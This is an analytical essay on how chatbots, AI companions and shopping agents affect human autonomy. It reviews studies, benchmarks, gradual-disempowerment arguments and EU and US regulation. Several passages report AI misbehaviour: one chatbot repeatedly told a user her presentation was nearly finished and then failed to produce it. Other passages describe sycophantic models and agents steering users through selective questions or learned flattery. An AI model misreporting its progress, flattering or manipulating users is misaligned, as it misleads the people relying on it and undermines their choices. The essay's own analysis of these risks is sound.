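People also use chatbots for company. Some "AI companions", chatbots designed for emotional conversation, have tens of millions of users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 404 regular users in which fun and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing, ahead of companionship.

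Needing company isn't in itself a failure of autonomy. The report uses "emotional dependence" only for a worse condition that involves intense craving, unhealthy submission and self-deception. It cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. That is about a million people, based on the roughly 700 million weekly users implied by the report's other figures. OpenAI's estimate is based on signs in people's messages, so it doesn't show whether the attachment harmed them or whether they had anyone else to talk to.

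Research on how AI companions affect people is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some studies associate heavy use with more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots can relieve loneliness, or that they have no measurable effect on dependence or social health. The effects seem to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and how people use it.

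Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the association between loneliness and heavy use doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely. The report notes that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use of AI. Few studies have followed users over long periods, which would help show whether loneliness or heavy use comes first.

The findings that chatbots relieve loneliness matter just as much. Loneliness is miserable, so a person benefits from feeling less of it, whatever happens to her autonomy. Her autonomy may also increase, since supportive relationships can give people the confidence to act on their own wishes. Chatbots designed for mental health care have produced small to moderate improvements in depression, which can make it hard to act on any wish.

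These results are compatible. A conversation with a companion app may comfort someone tonight, and over a year such conversations may still replace the phone calls that would have kept her friendships going. Buijsman and colleagues report that some users of Replika, a companion app, told researchers they could no longer go for a walk without it or used it instead of seeing people. Others may have had nobody to see. Taking the app away from them for the sake of their independence would be unkind, because it would leave them without company.

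Depending on an AI companion can also make it harder to refuse its advice. If Denise relied on a chatbot for comfort every night, she might hesitate to reject its opinion of her job, much as people hesitate to quarrel with their only friend. Its developer could also change its personality or shut it down without her having any say. She would be in a stronger position if she could still ask Omar the same question, because he might tell her bluntly that she is wrong.

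To detect this, a trial would need to measure more than loneliness. It would need to assign some people to use a companion regularly and others not to use one, follow them for about a year, and record how often they saw friends, whom they asked for advice, and whether they could stop using the companion when they wanted to.

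## Letting AI act for people

Even with good advice, Denise still has to fill in the forms and negotiate her salary. An AI agent could do both for her, which affects the external side of her autonomy, what she can bring about. Prunkl distinguishes between AI as a tool, which pursues a goal by a method someone has already specified, and AI in an agent's role, which finds its own method. In one of her hypothetical examples, two self-driving cars are on a narrow lane. Beatrix only wants to arrive safely and soon, but Adam, in the car ahead, is nervous and keeps braking, which delays her. He doesn't dare brake when her car is close, so her car learns to tailgate him.

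Prunkl treats the difference between using AI as a tool and letting it act for someone as one of degree. If Denise has software check the spelling in her resignation letter, she is using it as a tool. If she tells the software to find her a better-paid job, it decides where to apply and how to describe her, and she can object only to the decisions she sees.

### What daily users say they gain

The most detailed evidence of gains comes from interviews. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025, nearly all of them daily chatbot users. Participants kept video diaries of their AI use, then talked to the researchers for about two hours at home or at work. Twelve gave another interview.

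They most often said that AI had made them better able to shape their lives. They described gains in getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people and, least often, finding their way through institutions. Koh, a parent in Singapore, had known nothing about autism services and didn't know what to ask. After using a chatbot, Koh felt able to test whether clinicians were "worth their expertise". AI might help other people who have no expert to turn to in the same way, but this is one case, and nobody checked whether Koh had become a better judge of clinicians.

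The study did not report separately on disabled people, who may have more to gain from delegation than most. An agent can buy a train ticket for someone who can't use a badly designed booking site and might otherwise have to ask a relative.

Mistakes rarely discouraged participants from using AI. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot for an investor presentation, and it told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed to produce the presentation, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using the chatbot, partly because she credited it with helping her escape a religious cult.

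People with unstable lives reported the largest gains. Angela, who had lost a parent and was working several jobs, said AI had helped her reverse her prediabetes and get an abusive manager fired. A teacher with many friends used it mainly for paperwork. People with little other support may really gain the most, but they may also be the most likely to credit a chatbot with what they did themselves.

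Google funded the study, and the researchers deliberately chose keen users, so it leaves out people who had tried chatbots and given up. Beacock and colleagues also warn that people may feel more capable without being so. Some gains were clear, such as a door that one man fixed after sending a chatbot a photo of it. Checking others, such as the faster career progress that Charmaine credited to AI-drafted emails, would require a comparison with similar people who didn't use AI.

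### Instructions that leave something out

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that acted without supervision. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained with one another for a week, and nobody could step in or approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. When asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

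People leave things out of their instructions to an AI agent because they seem too obvious to mention. One employee's agent got him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly but didn't know that he didn't need a second one. A human helper can sometimes notice what the instructions left out. When Sarah sends John for groceries, he can see that her fridge already has milk in it.

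Agents are much better at following stated instructions than at working out what people have left unsaid. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that the newest models they tested almost never broke a stated rule about budget, colour or brand. Problems arose when the shopper hadn't said what mattered to her.

### What shopping agents go by

The researchers built a mock online shop that showed eight similar products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, then told each model to choose something good for a typical person.

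A product's position strongly affected whether the models chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and an identical one near the middle of the top row about five times as often. With that model or GPT-4.1, a product in the top row could cost about twice as much as the same product in the bottom row and still be chosen as often. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it could cost only 17% more. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

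The table shows how often each model would choose a product after a single change, if it had previously chosen that product 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models also made plain errors. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. Newer models generally made fewer such errors, and all of these models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But there is no correct dollar value for a shop's endorsement, so better models may continue to disagree about it. A shopper who hasn't said how much an endorsement matters to her gets a choice based on the model's valuation.

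Human shoppers also favour the top of the page, and the experiment didn't compare the models with people. But people who shop through the same model all get that model's habits in place of their own varied ones. In the stapler category, the agents never chose some brands. Sellers can also exploit such habits. When another AI rewrote one product's description without inventing features, the product's share of sales rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, in one case by 23.6 percentage points.

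How much an AI narrows a person's options depends on what she delegates to it. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) compares an assistant that recommends two products with an agent that selects one and leaves the customer to approve the purchase. The customer can compare the assistant's two recommendations and discover what she cares about, but she can only accept or reject the agent's selection.

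### Whose interests the agent serves

The models were slightly less likely to choose sponsored products, which is reassuring because it suggests that they discounted advertising. But they were more likely to choose products with the shop's own "Overall Pick" label, so a shop could steer them by deciding which products get it.

An agent's provider may also have something to sell. In the experiment on sponsored e-books described earlier, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a persuasive chatbot got far more people to choose the promoted books than ordinary search placement did. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that the experiment also let people trade their book for a dollar, and that by this measure persuasion did not significantly reduce how much they valued the book. Steering people between similar e-books may therefore do them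 little harm. It would be rash to assume the same about mortgages, and even when steering does no harm, the choice is not the person's own.

The same paper examines how an agent might steer people by choosing which questions to ask. If a car dealer's agent asks Denise how much luggage she carries but never how far she drives, it can recommend a large car that fits every answer she gave. She would have trouble noticing the bias because it comes from a question the agent didn't ask.

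### Approving a deal without seeing the alternatives

Amazon's Buy for Me feature has customers confirm the order details before it completes a purchase. A confirmation screen could have prevented the second snowboard. It is less useful against automation bias. Some Claude users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, even though they had read every word first. An order summary also doesn't show the better offer that the agent passed over.

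Anthropic tested whether people notice when their agent does badly. Besides the real market, it ran three simulated ones with the same employees and goods. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The average price was about $20, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65 that Haiku sold for $38.

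The employees saw the results of every market without knowing which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help significantly either.

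These colleagues were trading cheap things they could do without. In a job negotiation, the same percentage difference could cost Denise thousands of pounds a year, and she would have no second market to compare hers with. People who can afford the better agent would gain at the expense of people who can't, and both sides might be unaware of it.

### Do assistants leave decisions to the user?

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 language models support human agency, which it defines as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 user messages for each of six behaviours, and o3 graded the models' replies by taking off points for listed faults.

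| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for missing information that matters | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts the user's unusual priorities | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
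| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become a partner or a professional adviser | 33.0% |

The researchers also had 468 people grade 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the people's average was 0.58, while a typical person's agreement with the other people was 0.32. The grading is therefore about as good as one could expect, given how much people disagree about what supports agency.

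Asking clarifying questions matters most for delegation, because it gives people a chance to mention what they left out. Twelve of the older models scored below 10% on this, but four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. Newer models don't always score higher, though. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

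Anthropic's models did best overall and were the most likely to leave big decisions to the user. But they did worst at accepting unusual values, scoring 25%. In those tests, a user who cares a great deal about palindromes might have to choose between a palindrome and more money. A model that persuades her to take the money is putting someone else's priorities ahead of hers, even if those priorities are sensible.

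The test on big decisions is more debatable. Users ask the model to decide for them and give a reason, such as stress, but the model loses points if it decides. By Prunkl's standard, a person can delegate voluntarily and keep her autonomy. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that nobody should settle something like quitting a job after one short exchange, which seems right for Denise, whose chatbot knew neither her savings nor her rent. That assumption would be less convincing if the chatbot had spent an hour asking about them. The researchers say developers shouldn't try to maximise these scores. The tests also cover only single replies to invented users, so they don't measure how often an agent stops to ask halfway through a task.

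### Measuring influence in bits

A measure called empowerment concerns what a person can bring about, whatever an assistant says to her. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005. It is the most information that someone's actions can carry about what happens later:

Empowerment = the maximum of *I*(*A*; *S*) over all ways of choosing *A*

*A* is the action and *S* is the later state of the world. Their mutual information, *I*(*A*; *S*), is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about *S*. The unit is the bit, the information needed to identify which of two equally likely possibilities is true.

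Suppose Denise can get any one of four jobs by choosing it. If she is equally likely to choose each, her choice determines which of four outcomes happens, which gives her log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If her agent shows her only two of the jobs, she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If it also mixes up those two 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits. If it ignores her and takes whichever job it rates highest, she has none. The measure puts hiding options and misunderstanding orders on the same scale. It also reflects gains, since an agent that got her four more job offers would raise her from 2 bits to 3.

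People seem to care about this kind of influence. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the empowerment measure to a coding assistant that suggests the next piece of a program for the programmer to accept or reject.

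However, empowerment counts outcomes whether or not anyone wants them. If the two jobs the agent hid were night shifts two hundred miles away, Denise lost one bit of empowerment but nothing she cared about. If the four extra offers were all for jobs she would hate, the bit she gained was of no use to her. Raz's man in the pit might score quite well, because he can scratch his ear or eat at many different times. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) explains that more empowerment implies more expected reward only if rewards are spread evenly over the possible outcomes. People's wishes are rarely spread so evenly.

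*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) compares empowerment with measures based on people's goals. A goal-based measure would ignore the night shifts. But someone has to find out what Denise's goals are, and an agent that can influence her goals could raise her score by steering her toward easier ones.

### When everyone delegates

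Each person's influence can grow while the influence of people as a group shrinks. Suppose every haulage firm in a county replaces its bookkeepers with an AI agent. Each firm saves money, and a firm that refuses may lose customers to cheaper rivals. But the bookkeepers lose the power to strike for better pay, even though no single firm decided to take it away.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning to whole societies:

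1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Problems spread between systems, for instance when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
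6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

People could lose their say in government even if no AI seeks power and nobody plans it. The best historical evidence offered for this is that states that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, who tend to have less say. Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income wouldn't remove the danger, because the state would no longer need its citizens, who would rely on it for their income.

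Sharma and colleagues suggest an earlier stage where people compete with teams of humans and AI. If these teams perform better but their output reflects human values less well, a growing share of important work will move away from those values. The chatbot users in the interviews fit the general pattern in a small way, since they felt more capable but mostly did not feel they influenced government or the job market.

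Dependence on human labour is a weaker safeguard than this argument implies. Slave economies depended on human labour but did not serve the people who provided it. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable influence in many democracies. They could lose that influence if the workers who now support them, and expect to be pensioners one day, lost theirs.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still own the companies and machines, so the income would go to them. The likely result is extreme inequality among humans. Political leaders and company heads would have strong reasons to stay in charge, and honest AI advisers would warn them if they were losing control. The essay guesses that humanity as a whole is a tenth as likely to lose power this way as through misaligned AI or a small group taking over. This is a strong reply to the claim that everyone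 would lose power, but Denise, who owns no shares, could still lose hers. Legal ownership also doesn't guarantee control. For example, Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them.

The essay also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's control over their circumstances, because the AI would make fewer mistakes. That is plausible, but "well-aligned" doesn't specify whom the AI serves. A government's AI could serve the president, the civil service or the voters, who often want different things.

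Another reply is that people can deal with a gradual problem as it appears. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In them, societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against changes they feared. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to sway the public, and states to use AI surveillance to stop protests early. Jedlička's examples give good reason to expect resistance, but they aren't enough to predict whether it would succeed.

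Much depends on whether people can take back what they delegate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that dependence on AI amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. A shopper can cancel a shopping agent tomorrow. A county that has had no human bookkeepers for twenty years could train new ones, though this would take time. Citizens might be unable to regain their influence if their government replaced its police and soldiers with machines that never refuse an order.

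## Laws, company rules and the charge of paternalism

Someone whom software has manipulated has a legal complaint only if what happened to her fits a statute. In Europe, the most direct ban is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act. It forbids anyone to market or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
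2. Its objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
3. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone, despite the word "purposefully" in its text. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 note that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people reward them with good ratings. The guidelines allow persuasion that is open and respects the person's autonomy. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is. Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual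 Observatory, notes that the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 but that the guidelines are not binding, so courts may read the conditions differently.

Article 5(1)(b) is about exploiting people's vulnerabilities. A regulator must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. However, the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. One example in the guidelines is a game that uses AI to give each child unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. An adult whose only vulnerability is loneliness would probably have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

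### A companion and a feed under Article 5

Suppose Denise talks every night to a companion chatbot whose developer trained it on users' ratings. The chatbot agrees that her colleagues are plotting against her, and she resigns without savings. The table compares her case with that of an ordinary video feed.

| Condition | Sycophantic companion | Ordinary feed |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Arguable: learned flattery may count, but warmth alone would not | Doubtful if users know that the app ranks clips and can change how |
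| Distorted behaviour | Yes, if she resigned because of it | Possibly, if the ranking makes people watch much longer |
| Impaired decision | Likely, since she took its agreement for a judgement of the facts | Hard to show, since she knows what she is watching |
| Significant harm | Yes, she lost her income | Rarely from one evening, though harm can accumulate |

Even in the stronger case, a regulator would struggle to show that Denise would otherwise have stayed, because she was already thinking of leaving. But the ban also covers groups, and an experiment can supply that evidence for a group. If a company gave a random half of its users a more flattering version, and more people in that half than in the other quit their jobs, some of them would not otherwise have quit. Companies run such experiments all the time, so their own records often contain the best evidence against them.

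The harm condition also leaves out many wrongs that philosophers care about. For example, an AI-made version of the leasing company's fake shopkeeper would wrong Denise without breaking Article 5 if it didn't change her vote.

### What the Digital Services Act adds for feeds

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't require proof of significant harm. Article 27 requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options users have to change those criteria. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. These platforms must also assess and reduce certain risks to society, including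 risks to users' mental wellbeing.

A list of criteria in the terms and conditions is of little use to people who never read them. The right to an unprofiled feed is more useful, but only if the platform keeps the user's choice. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one. Two months later, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue checkmark misled people into thinking X had verified the account holder's identity.

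Three later cases concern how feeds hold people's attention:

- In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scroll could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.
- In July it told Meta to change features of Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026).
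- In November it challenged the ranking of TikTok's "For You" feed. European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image.

Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called the November case the first in which EU regulators directly challenged engagement-based ranking on a major platform. With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch.

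That remedy is close to what critics of revealed preference have asked for, but it may not keep people out of rabbit holes, since a sad person may ask for sad videos. Outsiders also can't check the Commission's testing, because the Commission keeps some of its methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

All three findings were preliminary. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns a separate case on scam advertisements, describes the steps that follow. The company can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission must complete these steps before it can decide that the company broke the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

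### The proposed off switch

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the directive predates the "data and attention economy". The proposal is not yet law. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, has taken a position, and the rules would apply only a year after entering into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

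Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive interfaces to every business that sells to consumers online. The DSA's ban covers only platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already governs. Apple, Google, TikTok and others had argued that existing law was enough, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The DSA's exclusion gives some reason to doubt this, as does the spread of deceptive designs even where they were probably already illegal.

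Article 17 concerns features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and some interactions with AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that adults could switch off any feature that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. The proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Consumer law could therefore protect Denise's decision to let the next clip play at ten o'clock, even though she bought nothing.

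Sibony and colleagues also welcome the recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable. But the wording covers only circumstances grave enough "to impair the consumer's judgment". A bereavement might qualify, but being tired at eleven at night probably would not, although it is a common reason for failing to stop.

A separate proposal from September, the KIDS Act, would ban platforms from recommending content to children based only on engagement signals. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

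### Statutes and juries in the United States

American states have mostly tried to protect minors. California's 2024 law on addictive feeds, SB 976, bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. New York passed a similar law the same year. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules for applying it. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand against a challenge by NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, but blocked a provision on hiding "like" counts.

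Both states also regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a companion to tell users that it is not human, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. If Denise had talked to one from 8:00 to 11:15, she would have been told at 8:00 and again at 11:00. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires similar reminders, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. Both laws require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. An early draft of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed that provision. The final law therefore addresses emergencies and disclosure more than gradual dependence.

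Lawsuits have gone further than these statutes. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their apps and awarded $6 million, including punitive damages, to a young woman who had used them since childhood. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Her lawyers had to persuade jurors that negligent design was a substantial factor in the harm she suffered, not that feeds harm the average user. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. Neither verdict binds other courts, and appeals can overturn such verdicts. TikTok has also settled a case in Alabama, though Commission officials told reporters that the settlement addressed the recommender system in less depth than their own case.

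Chatbot makers have faced similar claims. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after talking for months with a Character.AI companion chatbot, and his mother sued the company. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to rule, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The company settled in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the chatbot had caused his death.

### What AI companies ask of their models

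Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI remain voluntary. Two voluntary documents deal directly with users' autonomy: the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has revised several times.

| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
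| Decisions | Respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives, though Claude may voice concern | Help users pursue their own goals, with no agenda of the model's own |
| Manipulation | Use only legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, never tricks that exploit psychological weaknesses | Don't steer users by manipulation or concealment, and don't flatter them |
| Dependence | Allow reliance that the person would endorse on reflection | Support users' ties to other people, and don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance |

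Anthropic's standard for reliance is close to Christman's test of authenticity. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude should just provide it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether they have other support. Anthropic also suggests that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This resembles the hidden-influence test.

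The weakness of Anthropic's standard is that Claude has to guess what a stranger would endorse, often from a few messages. OpenAI relies more on specific rules and sample replies, which are easier to check. But a rule against encouraging isolation gives little guidance on how to respond to a user who was already isolated and is glad to have a chatbot to talk to.

Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Anthropic's models did best overall on HumanAgencyBench but worst at accepting unusual values, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to respect people's choices. Those models were older than the constitution, so the result doesn't show whether the constitution has helped.

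The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found dozens of instruments that seek to build ethics and human rights into AI systems, but they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. The panel also linked sycophantic AI to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. A company could make its promises testable by publishing how often each new model breaks each company rule in ordinary conversations.

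### Who decides what people really want

*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) argues that manipulative and addictive designs can systematically undermine users' autonomy, and that they are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. On this view, the law should protect the plans people make when calm from products that profit when people abandon those plans.

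Opponents call this paternalism, meaning interference with a person's choices for her own good. Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that whoever claims to know a person's "real" self can ignore what she actually wants and coerce her in the name of that self. The economist Robert Sugden and his co-authors make a related objection to behavioural economics. They doubt that each of us has an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences hidden by our errors. If they are right, Denise's plan at eight o'clock and her wish for another clip at ten are both hers, and calling the earlier one authentic is a value judgement.

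The problem arises even in official estimates of harm. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. To calculate that figure, someone has to decide which of the hours consumers spent count as lost.

The think tank ITIF (2026) was blunter, accusing EU officials of "cosplaying product managers". It argued that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause it, and that defining addictive features by "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too.

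The clinical point would matter more if the Commission were proposing treatment, but an off switch, like a mute button, can be useful to people without a diagnosis. The point about books is stronger. Thriller writers end chapters on cliffhangers so that readers won't put the book down, and "designed to encourage compulsive use" might describe that too. A feed differs from a thriller because it has no last page and adjusts to each person's resistance. Legislators who want to exclude thrillers would do better to name those properties than to rely on the word "excessive".

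Berlin's warning is strongest against rules that fix an outcome for everybody, such as a legal maximum of one hour a day, and much weaker when the standard comes from the person herself. Mill thought that an official could hold back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But where the danger was uncertain, Mill would only have warned him and let him decide. Likewise, an adult who knows how a feed affects her evenings and still wants it should be free to use it.

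Leaving companies unregulated doesn't let users decide either, since a company has already chosen what its feed will reward. But people can leave a company more easily than a legal system, though the students who would have paid to rid their campus of TikTok found it hard to leave.

### Limits, defaults, children and duties on firms

The charge of paternalism is weakest against limits that people set for themselves, because no official or company has to guess what they want. The experiment with screen-time limits shows that many people will use them. Few of us think people lose autonomy when they bind their later selves by signing up for a course or giving a friend their car keys. The same applies when Denise sets a limit at eight o'clock that overrules what she wants at ten, though a purist could object. However, few people look for such tools unprompted, and a company that sells attention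 has little reason to advertise them.

Defaults reach everyone, including people who never open the settings. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She is an adviser at the campaign group EDRi, which had called for such a default in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026). She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people blamed the law. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in, though people who already want action aren't typical consumers.

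Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 400 of them want autoplay, and 80% of people never change a default. Turning autoplay on by default leaves 480 people (80% of 600) with a feature they don't want, while turning it off leaves 320 (80% of 400) without one they do want. If exactly half wanted autoplay, either default would leave the same number of people with the wrong setting. The Netflix users in the autoplay experiment were split on whether it was worth having.

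When opinion is that evenly divided, the company's incentives are a good reason to make "off" the default. A company has a reason to tell people about a feature that increases viewing, but not to tell them how to disable it. It might pester them to turn the feature on, but the proposal would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The argument doesn't extend to every feature. Few people would want a feed with all ranking switched off by default, so for ranking it may be better to ask each new user to choose.

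Special protection for children is the easiest kind to defend, since adults' claim against paternalism rests on their ability to govern themselves, and children are still acquiring it. But it creates two problems. A platform can't identify children without checking adults too, which burdens people who want to stay anonymous. A parental-consent rule gives control to the parent, and a 16-year-old who is working out their sexuality may have good reasons not to ask for consent. The KIDS Act's limit on engagement signals avoids this second problem because it restricts the platform without giving anyone a veto over the teenager.

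Duties on firms shift the work of preventing harm from users to the people who understand the software. They are also less paternalistic than limits on users, because they leave users free to decide how long to watch. In its own risk assessments, TikTok had identified some of the problems that the Commission raised in November. Martin also cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok had kept about a tenth of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A company that can measure a harm this precisely can reasonably be expected to act on the result.

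But a duty can take away something that some users liked, so ITIF's complaint about officials designing products has some merit. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring a result and leaving the design to the company. For example, a platform might have to ask a random sample of users whether each session went on longer than they wanted, let independent researchers check the answers, and reduce the share of sessions that did. Guilt would lead some users to say yes too often, as it may have for the phone users who said they should stop and carried on. The measure would still reflect people's own wishes better than a list of forbidden features.

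### Is ranking speech?

In the United States, a rule about ranking may also violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government can't dictate what a newspaper puts on its front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court took a similar view of platforms that compile other people's posts according to the platforms' own standards. But the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave, without any independent standards about content.

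That exception could matter a lot for feeds like X's, which learn what is relevant from users' behaviour. The more a company relies on predicted clicks instead of its own editorial judgement, the weaker its claim to be an editor. But X still filters some posts, and most feeds combine users' behaviour with the company's own standards. In the California case, the appeals court thought that whether a feed is expressive depends on the facts about it, which is partly why NetChoice's challenge to the whole law failed.

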